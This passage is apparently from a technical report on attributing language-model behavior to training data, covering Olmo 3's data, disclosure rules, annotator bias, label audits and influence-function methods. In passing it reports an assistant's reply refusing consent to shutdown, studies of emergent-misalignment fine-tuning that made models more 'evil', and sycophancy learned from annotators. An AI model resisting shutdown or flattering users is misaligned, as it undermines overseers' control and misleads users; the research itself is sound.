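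Tülu 3 data entered Olmo 3's training at several stages. Ettinger and colleagues put 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 SFT data into midtraining, or 1.1% of that stage. They sampled about 1.45 million documents from a pool of 1.95 million. The pool included examples that Ai2 had created for Tülu 3 and then filtered out. The published Tülu 3 mix has only about 940,000 prompts, so someone who read all of it would still miss much of the Tülu 3 data used in Olmo 3.

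Post-training also used Tülu 3 data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a table from the Olmo 3 report that lists four Tülu 3 datasets of math and Python problems, totaling 254,936 examples, in the SFT mix for Olmo 3 Instruct. The same four datasets supplied 26,362 items of preference data.

This makes attribution harder. If a researcher removes a Tülu 3 example from the SFT data and retrains, the base model may already have learned from another copy, in which case the test measures only the effect of the later exposure. For example, roughly 250 false-invention questions taught Tülu 3 to deny true facts. If they were in the midtraining pool and Ai2 sampled it evenly, around 180 of them trained Olmo 3's base model before post-training began. Rosser and Lee found that filtering Olmo 3's SFT data often had little effect, and they cite the overlap between the midtraining and SFT data as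 preliminary evidence that midtraining had already produced many of the behaviors.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the special chat markers for midtraining and joined the messages with blank lines, so a search for exact duplicates of the full formatted text would miss the copies. A reviewer has to strip the markers first and compare only the words. A full test would also have to repeat midtraining, which took about a day and a half on 1,024 GPUs for the 32-billion-parameter model.

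### What developers make public

All of this is known only because Ai2 publishes its data. The Olmo 3 table lists a dataset named "Hardcoded" with 69 examples, which anyone can download and read. The name suggests fixed answers to particular questions, perhaps about the model's identity.

Frontier developers publish much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is more than 240 pages long, but less than one page describes the training data. The only goal Anthropic states for post-training is an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the company's intentions for the model. Anthropic also reports on a review of its training data, but outsiders cannot repeat the review without the data.

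Anthropic was a little more specific about sources in the earlier Claude 4 card, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes. That card lists data-labeling services, paid contractors, users who had opted in and data generated within the company. The corresponding sentence for Opus 4.8 doesn't mention users or contractors, although a separate paragraph covers crowd workers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the post-training dataset in one sentence, which lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google a zero on disclosure of how it acquires data.

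A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points and when the datasets were first used. The first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, described the data broadly, without details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, points out that Anthropic gave no dates of first use and put the size of its data at "billions of tokens", which is probably too low by several orders of magnitude.

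### Whether the EU template would reveal 300 examples

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, explicitly including alignment and fine-tuning. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

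The details depend on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, a provider must name those that exceed 3% of all the public data it used of that type, such as text. A general description is enough for the rest.
- For private datasets from third parties, it must give names only if their use is already publicly known.
- For model-generated data, it must name the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market. It does not have to disclose the system prompt or the filter.
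- For data from human annotators whom the provider commissioned, a narrative description is enough.

Providers do not have to disclose the exact mix, and they report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the lowest of which is under a billion tokens.

A set of 300 examples with 500 tokens each comes to 150,000 tokens. If a developer used a trillion tokens of public text, the 3% threshold would be 30 billion tokens, or 200,000 times the size of the set. So the set would almost never appear in a summary that follows the template. Some modified models are an exception because their summaries need to cover only the data used for the modification. A public set of 300 examples could then exceed 3%, and the provider would have to name it, but naming it would not disclose what the examples contain.

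The European Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights while protecting trade secrets, so it is unfair to fault it for not being an audit of behavior. But the completed summaries are vague even by the template's own standard. OpenAI names one public dataset for GPT-6 Astra, Common Crawl. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists types of teacher models, such as large language models, but doesn't name any. Under "other sources," where work by commissioned annotators belongs, Anthropic mentions only physical texts it acquired. It mentions preference data elsewhere in the summary but doesn't say who produced it.

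Compliance has improved. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. Their online tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries, with 46 models apparently still lacking one. It grades summaries from A+ to F. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summaries for two models from the small French developer Pleias received an A+ on both. Even a perfect grade does not guarantee that a reader could find a particular group of 300 examples.

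### A record for a single example

A developer could keep a full record of every example in a set this small. If each record holds six drafts and a system prompt, at about 2 KB each, 300 records take up roughly 4 MB. The table shows a possible record for the church-bell example, with an invented history.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Number 142, with a fingerprint of the text computed without chat markers |
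| Purpose | To admit ignorance about obscure local facts |
| Source of the prompt | A user's chat of March 3, 2026; the user's training setting was on; a script replaced the village's name |
| Source of the response | Six drafts from one teacher model, with its exact version |
| System prompt | Full text of version 4, including an instruction to admit when no reliable source exists |
| Filter | An LLM judge with version 2 of the criteria; score 8, minimum 7; the five rejected drafts remain on file |
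| Edits | Contractor 17 added the suggestion to try the county archive on March 9, under version 3 of the writing guide; both versions remain on file |
| Terms | The privacy policy and the teacher's terms of use in force on those dates |
| Related items | Four rewordings in the same set; one preference pair in which this response is the preferred one |
| Use in training | SFT mix 12, three epochs; midtraining mix 5, without chat markers |

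The last two fields matter most for a retraining test. A reviewer who removed only number 142 would leave four rewordings and a preference pair that teach the same thing. Even after removing those, the reviewer would start from a base model that had already trained on the midtraining copy.

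## Who writes and judges the examples

According to the record for the church-bell example, contractor 17 added the suggestion to try the county archive. This hardly matters if contractor 17 edited only that example, but if they edited 100 of the 300 examples, the model may learn to send people to archives whatever their question. An auditor therefore needs to know how annotators' habits, instructions and values get into the data, and how to distinguish a mistaken judgment from one the auditor just doesn't share.

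### InstructGPT's labelers

One of the best documented groups of annotators is still an early one, the roughly 40 contractors who helped OpenAI turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired these labelers through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them with a test. OpenAI compared applicants' rankings and flags for sensitive text with the researchers' own, graded responses the applicants wrote, and asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize. The test therefore favored people who already judged as the researchers did. In a survey that 19 labelers answered, 75% were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, and 17% were American.

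The labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned against evaluating a model with the same people who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks in their labeling. So OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test. This second group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

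Ouyang and colleagues also split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the other labelers with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other people in the same pool. The test could not detect a taste that the whole pool shared.

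Few developers have since published this much. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found almost no information about annotators' backgrounds or training in reports on major models after 2022.

### Habits in written demonstrations

SFT trains the model on the whole response, so an annotator's usual greeting or closing offer of help can shape the model even if no one has judged that habit to be good.

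Annotators may also choose the subject of an example. InstructGPT's labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts (89%) in its supervised fine-tuning set, while customers supplied 80% of the prompts for its reward model. OpenAI built some of the fine-tuning items by combining one labeler's instruction with different sets of examples, so the labelers had fewer separate ideas than the number of items suggests.

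### Habits in rankings

An annotator who ranks responses can only choose among those a model has produced, so the annotator's habits affect the data only when the responses differ in ways those habits favor or penalize. But if a habit tips many choices in the same direction, the reward model will learn it. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came from their own instruction to reward humility about what one knows, which the labelers may have followed perfectly.

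Annotators' judgments also depend on how a developer asks for them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators' scores for individual responses sometimes contradicted their choices between the same responses. They explained their choices by pointing to differences, such as one response being "a bit unnatural", but explained their scores mostly by describing what was good about the response.

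HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, shows how one set of judgments can supply both demonstrations and comparisons. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of these pairs, first using the preferred responses as demonstrations and then training on the comparisons. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. As one would expect from those percentages, the demonstrations seemed to make the models slightly more toxic and the comparisons slightly less so, but the changes were small enough to be noise.

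In a much larger effect, the share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Li and colleagues suggest that annotators had favored responses that agree with the user.

An auditor can also search for such tastes without guessing them in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find what annotators reward. This type of network breaks text representations down into features people can interpret. They found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. According to an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten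 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. A reviewer could compare such a short list with the annotators' written instructions in an afternoon.

### Three authors and 300 examples

Suppose three authors write 100 examples each, and an auditor wants to know how often careful writers in general would suggest another source when they can't answer. Each author has a personal tendency to do so, which makes two examples by the same author more alike than two by different authors. Let ρ be the correlation between examples by the same author, m the number each author writes, n the total and σ² the variance of a single example. The variance of the average is then

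Var = (σ² / n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 300 examples carry as much information about writers in general as roughly 28 independent ones (300/10.9). If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be 9.5 percentage points instead of 2.9.

| Authors | Examples each | Design effect | Equivalent independent examples |
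|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 10.9 | 28 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.9 | 77 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.9 | 158 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |

Asking the same three authors for more examples hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 3/0.1, or 30.

The formula assumes that all authors write the same number of examples, that any two examples by one author are equally correlated, and that the authors are an independent random sample of the writers the auditor cares about. If one author wrote 200 examples and the other two wrote 50 each, the equivalent number would fall to about 19. If all three used the same style guide, it would fall further, because examples by different authors would also resemble one another.

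An auditor also has to estimate the correlation separately for each property. It may be close to 1 for a favorite closing phrase, so that the 300 examples count as three, and close to 0 for whether a date is correct. The formula describes how well the set represents a range of writers, not how strongly it affects the model. Three authors with a consistent style may well teach the model that style faster than 300 authors with different styles. That is fine if the developer wants that style, as OpenAI presumably did when one professional writer wrote the answers for PALMS.

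InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same batch.

### What 73% agreement can mean

Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability

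a² + (1 − a)²

For InstructGPT's 72.6%, a is about 0.84. In a set of 300 pairs with one label each, about 49 labels would be wrong.

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but about 55% of the pairs are toss-ups on which people split evenly. Agreement is again 72.6%, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

Collecting several labels per pair helps somewhat. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labels matched the researchers' labels 72% of the time, and the most common label among three annotators matched them 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs that were toss-ups, voting would not have helped. If it all came from independent errors, agreement should have risen to about 78%, close to the actual result. But sincere minority views would produce the same figures, so a vote can identify the majority's view but can't show that the minority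 was wrong. Even this check is mostly impossible for InstructGPT because most of its comparisons had only one label.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that an annotator may also have no preference but have to click on something. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) looks for signs of such differences in annotators' mouse movements as they read. Re-reading was associated with agreement, while long, looping paths between the prompt and the responses were associated with disagreement. These are only correlations, but they might help a reviewer decide which labels to ask about.

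### Whether disagreement follows demographics

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants rated 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. In 85% of cases, people gave the same response different ratings, though this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

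These differences carried over when Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on each group's ratings separately. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores about 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. But raters within each group also disagreed considerably, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.33 and 0.44.

Other studies find weaker demographic effects. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that choices were consistent across nationality, age and gender in about 23,000 annotations, although most of the annotators lived in the United States or Britain. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites an experiment in which demographic information did not help a model predict individual ratings. The subject matter of the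 prompts probably explains part of the difference, since Ali and colleagues chose prompts on which men and women were likely to disagree.

Professional background may matter more for a specialized dataset. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed about the safety of responses because they held different clinical philosophies. If two clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot should ask directly about suicidal thoughts, averaging their scores produces a rating that neither would agree with.

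### Detecting labeler bias

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried to find biased labels by their effect on a reward model. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reversed some labels, so that 6.56% wrongly favored the longer response. In a second version, 4.17% wrongly favored the more sycophantic response. They then used influence functions to estimate whether each pair raised or lowered the reward model's loss on a trusted validation set, in which the preferred responses were concise or free of flattery.

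The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. It worked with as few as 50 validation pairs, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when these pairs came from a different dataset.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious pairs judged 47 labels wrong and 38 right, and called the other 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. A reviewer who read the flagged pairs first would therefore find mistakes more than three times as fast, but reversing all 100 labels would make 38 correct ones wrong.

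The validation set determines what counts as bias. If it favors concise responses, the method will flag annotators who like detail, whether they are careless or have different readers in mind. Min and colleagues use this in a simulation where a non-expert, Bob, adjusts his labeling to match an expert, Alice, who weighs correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. After the method identified the labels that helped or hurt most on Alice's 432 pairs, Bob's agreement with her rose by 15.8%. The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob would give each response the same scores on these qualities, which real annotators would not do.

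### The HH-RLHF label audit

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF for suspect labels without training a model first. Their method compares each pair with others on similar subjects:

1. An embedding model finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the conversation and both responses and assigns a probability to the one the annotator preferred. It does this once with no example and once with each of the 15 neighbors as a worked example.
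3. The software averages the changes in log-probability and compares the result with those of the neighbors. It flags the 5.3% of pairs whose scores are furthest from the median in either direction.
4. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads each flagged pair beside the neighbor that contradicts it most and decides whether either label is objectively wrong.

The judge found a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons, which gave 3,873 flawed pairs. It judged the flagged pair to be at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs. In one error from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home, and the annotator preferred a response that suggests trying to drive first as a test.

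Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the data, starting from the 160,490 pairs their software could process. The table shows how often each model favored the response with the better label.

| Training data | Pairs | All 8,535 test pairs | 142 test pairs with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Sanitized: confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 71.83% |
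| Metric-only: flagged pairs deleted without a judge | 152,146 | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Repaired: reversed labels corrected, other confirmed errors deleted | 159,516 | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The largest gain on the full test is half a percentage point. A second Repaired run, on an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55%, so two runs on the same data differed by almost that much. On the 142 corrected pairs, the largest gain is five pairs.

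A follow-up by Song and colleagues gives better evidence. They continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each of two versions, Repaired and Uncleaned. On the corrected pairs, the Repaired models averaged 71.9% and the Uncleaned ones 68.3%, and every Repaired model beat every Uncleaned one. On the full test with corrected labels, the difference was only 0.15 points. Repairing the labels seems to help on the kind of pair where annotators made mistakes but makes almost no difference elsewhere.

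During training on the uncleaned data, the model favored the labeled response in only 41% of the pairs confirmed as mislabeled, compared with 71% of clean pairs. The rest of the data apparently outweighed the bad labels. A set of 300 pairs used alone offers less protection against bad labels, especially if it has only a few pairs on a given subject.

Some of the confirmed errors may be labels that correctly followed the annotators' instructions. The judge's instructions put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, whereas annotators in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF had judged only how helpful a response was.

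### Language models as annotators

Song and colleagues used Gemini as the only LLM judge for the training data, but added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 for 448 flagged test pairs. Gemini found a contradiction in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Any two judges agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Random verdicts at the same rates would make two judges agree on 54% to 57% of the pairs, so the margin over chance is small, although the pairs were chosen to be hard. A developer who replaced Gemini with Claude would have corrected a noticeably different set of labels.

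Results are better on ordinary pairs. *TaP* (2025) compared labels from language models with those of three PhD students on 300 randomly chosen pairs and concluded that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. All three students were native Chinese speakers with an interest in computer science, so the test provides little evidence about other people's preferences. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgments with those of ten demographic groups and found mismatches that persisted across models and tasks.

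A language model that labels a whole set resembles the single author in the first row of the table above. It doesn't get tired, and Gemini gave the same verdict both times on about 91% of the HH-RLHF training pairs it judged twice. But consistency also means that any bias will affect all 300 examples, and asking the same model again won't reveal it.

### Removing minority judgments or keeping them

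The argument for removing labels that disagree with the majority, or giving them less weight, is that many are mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their labels accordingly. On a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%. However, an LLM judges that benchmark, so the gain shows closer agreement with one model's judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help.

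The case for keeping them is partly about fairness. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that when several judgments are valid, the way a developer combines them decides which ones the model can learn from. There is also some evidence that keeping them makes training work better. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
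|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The full-agreement result is weak evidence for this, because only about 15% of responses had full agreement, so that training set was much smaller. The result for the average is more informative, because the average gives each response a single label, as a majority vote does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. So most of the benefit may come from recording how strongly people objected, which doesn't require showing the model that they disagreed. A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that the model serves the minority better.

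Neither Song and colleagues' filter nor an estimate of reliability can distinguish a careless annotator from a well-informed one whom the others outvote. Suppose a nurse judges 12 of the 300 pairs, all about drug doses, and rejects confident answers that the other annotators like. Both methods might treat the nurse's labels as errors. Song and colleagues protect prompts on rare subjects from deletion, but that wouldn't help if other annotators had labeled similar questions. Testing the model on more labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal that the nurse's corrections had been lost, since those annotators share the mistake.

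With a set this small, a developer can ask the annotators instead. Three labels for each of 300 pairs come to 900 judgments, and only the pairs where annotators disagree need discussion. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons when they labeled alone, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from people giving in to a confident colleague, so it helps to have annotators write down their reasons before the discussion. If an annotator withdraws a label after seeing the other side's reasons, the label was probably a mistake. If the nurse still defends all 12, the developer has to decide which answer the model should give about doses, and should record that decision along with the labels it overruled.

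## Influence functions: estimating what one example did

The influence functions that Min and colleagues used to find biased labels come from statistics, where Hampel described them in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Influence functions score each example separately, whereas TURF traces a behavior to a feature that many examples share.

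### From extra weight to a change in behavior

Suppose a developer trains on n examples and arrives at the weights θ that minimize the average loss

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

where L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example i. At the minimum the gradient of J is zero, because the examples' gradients cancel out. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where the gradients cancel again:

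∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0, that gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The weights move against z's gradient, which lowers the loss on z. The inverse of H makes them move further in directions where the loss curves less. If the curvature is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a gradient of 1 in each moves the weights at a rate of 0.25 in the first direction and 4 in the second.

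The last step goes from weights to behavior. Let f(θ) be any differentiable measurement of the model, such as the log-probability of the response that suggests the county archive. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate ∇f(θ)ᵀ · dθ/dε, where the ᵀ turns the gradient of f into a row, so that the product is a single number. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

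change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

If f is a log-probability, a negative result means that removing z would make the response less likely, so z supported it. Papers differ in their sign conventions, and many leave out the 1/n because it doesn't affect the ranking of the examples.

### A model that predicts one number

In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ and always predicts θ. If the loss is ½(y − θ)², the gradient is θ − y and the second derivative is 1, so H = 1. The best θ is the mean of the data. If f is the prediction, then ∇f = 1, and the estimated effect of removing an example is (θ − y)/n.

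For the data 0, 0, 0, 10, the model predicts 2.5. The estimated effect of removing the 10 is (2.5 − 10)/4, or −1.875. Retraining on the three zeros gives a prediction of 0, so the true change is −2.5. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with the 10 still in the data. Removing the 10 leaves three quarters of that curvature, and dividing −1.875 by 0.75 gives the true change of −2.5.

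Now take the data 0, 0, 10, 10, for which the model predicts 5.

| What is removed | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 in 0, 0, 0, 10 | −1.875 | −2.5 |
| One 10 in 0, 0, 10, 10 | −1.25 | −1.67 |
| Both 10s in 0, 0, 10, 10 | −2.5 (sum of two estimates) | −5 |

Even if the score for each example were exact, adding the scores up would understate the effect of removing a group. In the last row, removing either 10 alone gives a true change of −1.67, and two of these add up to −3.33. Removing both gives −5, because removing the second 10 has twice the effect once the first is gone.

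In this model, the estimate for removing k of n examples is the true change times (1 − k/n). With 300 examples, the error is a third of a percent for removing one and 10% for removing 30. The estimate can be much less accurate for neural networks, for example when ten examples about drug doses together control a behavior but no single one is necessary.

### Why nobody can compute H for a large model

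The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. LoRA shrinks the Hessian, but not enough to make it practical to store. A rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, so its Hessian would fit in 34 GB, but the Hessian for a model with 200 such adapters would need about 1,400 terabytes.

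The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Developers usually stop before that, and many settings of the weights give the same loss. H can then have directions with zero or negative curvature, and the inverse may not exist. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use the standard fix of replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and adding a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then contains (G + λI)⁻¹ instead of H⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

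This repair changes what the formula estimates. The new target is the proximal Bregman response function, which Grosse and colleagues credit to Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The function starts from the trained model and gives z slightly more weight, while penalizing changes to the model's parameters or its outputs on the training data. This is a small adjustment to a finished model, not a new training run without z. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret their scores as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining.

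### EK-FAC

An older algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the product of the inverse and a gradient by repeated correction, often over thousands of steps that each cost at least as much as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. It works in four steps:

1. Treat every layer separately, ignoring any curvature that links two layers.
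2. For one token, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the gradient s at its outputs. Assume that these vary independently. The layer's part of G then splits into two small matrices, A (the average of aaᵀ) and S (the average of ssᵀ).
3. Find the main directions of A and S, and measure how much the gradients really vary along each combination of them. This is the eigenvalue correction.
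4. Add λ to each of these measurements and divide by the result, which does the work of inverting the matrix.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the full block of G has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S together have 34 million. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, and they applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Once the approximation is ready, a researcher computes (G + λI)⁻¹∇f once for each behavior and multiplies the result by each training example's gradient. The remaining compute goes to calculating those gradients. Doing so for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of theirs. With 300 examples, it takes about as much as one epoch of training on them.

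One test case was an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared only short strings of words with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely as the crew prepares to leave. Influence was generally spread over many sequences. A training sequence's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the test prompt and its completion.

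These results are for pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote the shutdown reply. Grosse and colleagues also checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response rather than against retraining, and did not determine how well that response describes what happens in training.

### Gradient tracing and projected gradients

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. It adds up the immediate effect of z on another example z′ over every step t that used z:

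TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ · gₜ(z′) · gₜ(z)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate and gₜ the gradient at step t. Each term is the one-step estimate for a training update, apart from the batch size. In practice, researchers compute these terms at a few saved checkpoints, and the simplest version, gradient similarity, uses only the final checkpoint.

TracIn doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum, but it doesn't account for how later steps change an example's effect. It would still fully count the effect that Speck and Shepard could no longer detect at the end of training. In the one-number model, at the final prediction of 2.5, the 10 still pulls up with a force of 7.5 and each zero pulls down with 2.5. If training continues, each example's running total keeps growing even though the prediction no longer moves. TracIn can therefore rank examples, but the size of its scores doesn't predict how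 much removing an example would change the model.

Other methods compress the gradients themselves. TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. With 4,096 numbers per example, the curvature matrix has 16.8 million entries, which a computer can easily invert. The compressed gradients of 300 examples take about 5 MB, and a researcher can reuse them for every new question about the model's behavior.

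LESS (Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses compressed gradients to choose instruction-tuning data. Most developers train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight, so LESS rescales the training gradients in the same way. It compares only the directions of gradients, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the ranking.

### Attributing to a concept instead of a response

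A response contains incidental details as well as the behavior an auditor cares about, and an influence score for the response reflects both. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model that recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity verification and privacy. When they grouped the training data that ordinary influence functions identified as influential, the topics included legal terms, tax relief and food.

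Their alternative changes only f. At a chosen layer, the model represents its input x as a vector of activations a(x, θ), and some directions in that space correspond to concepts such as malice or flattery. Researchers can find such a direction v with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, or with a sparse autoencoder. The measured behavior is then how strongly the concept is active:

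f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

For the same response about revenge, this version returned training examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of them from the harmful part of the data.

Kowal and colleagues also show that two much faster scores roughly approximate theirs. The projection difference is v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y is the response in the training data and y′ is what the model would have written by itself. The vector filter drops the second term and scores an example by v · a(x, y), so it can flag responses the model would have given anyway and has little to learn from. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two figures exclude the time needed to approximate the Hessian.

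To compare the methods, the researchers fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions and faulty math solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had an LLM judge score the models from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

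The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes.

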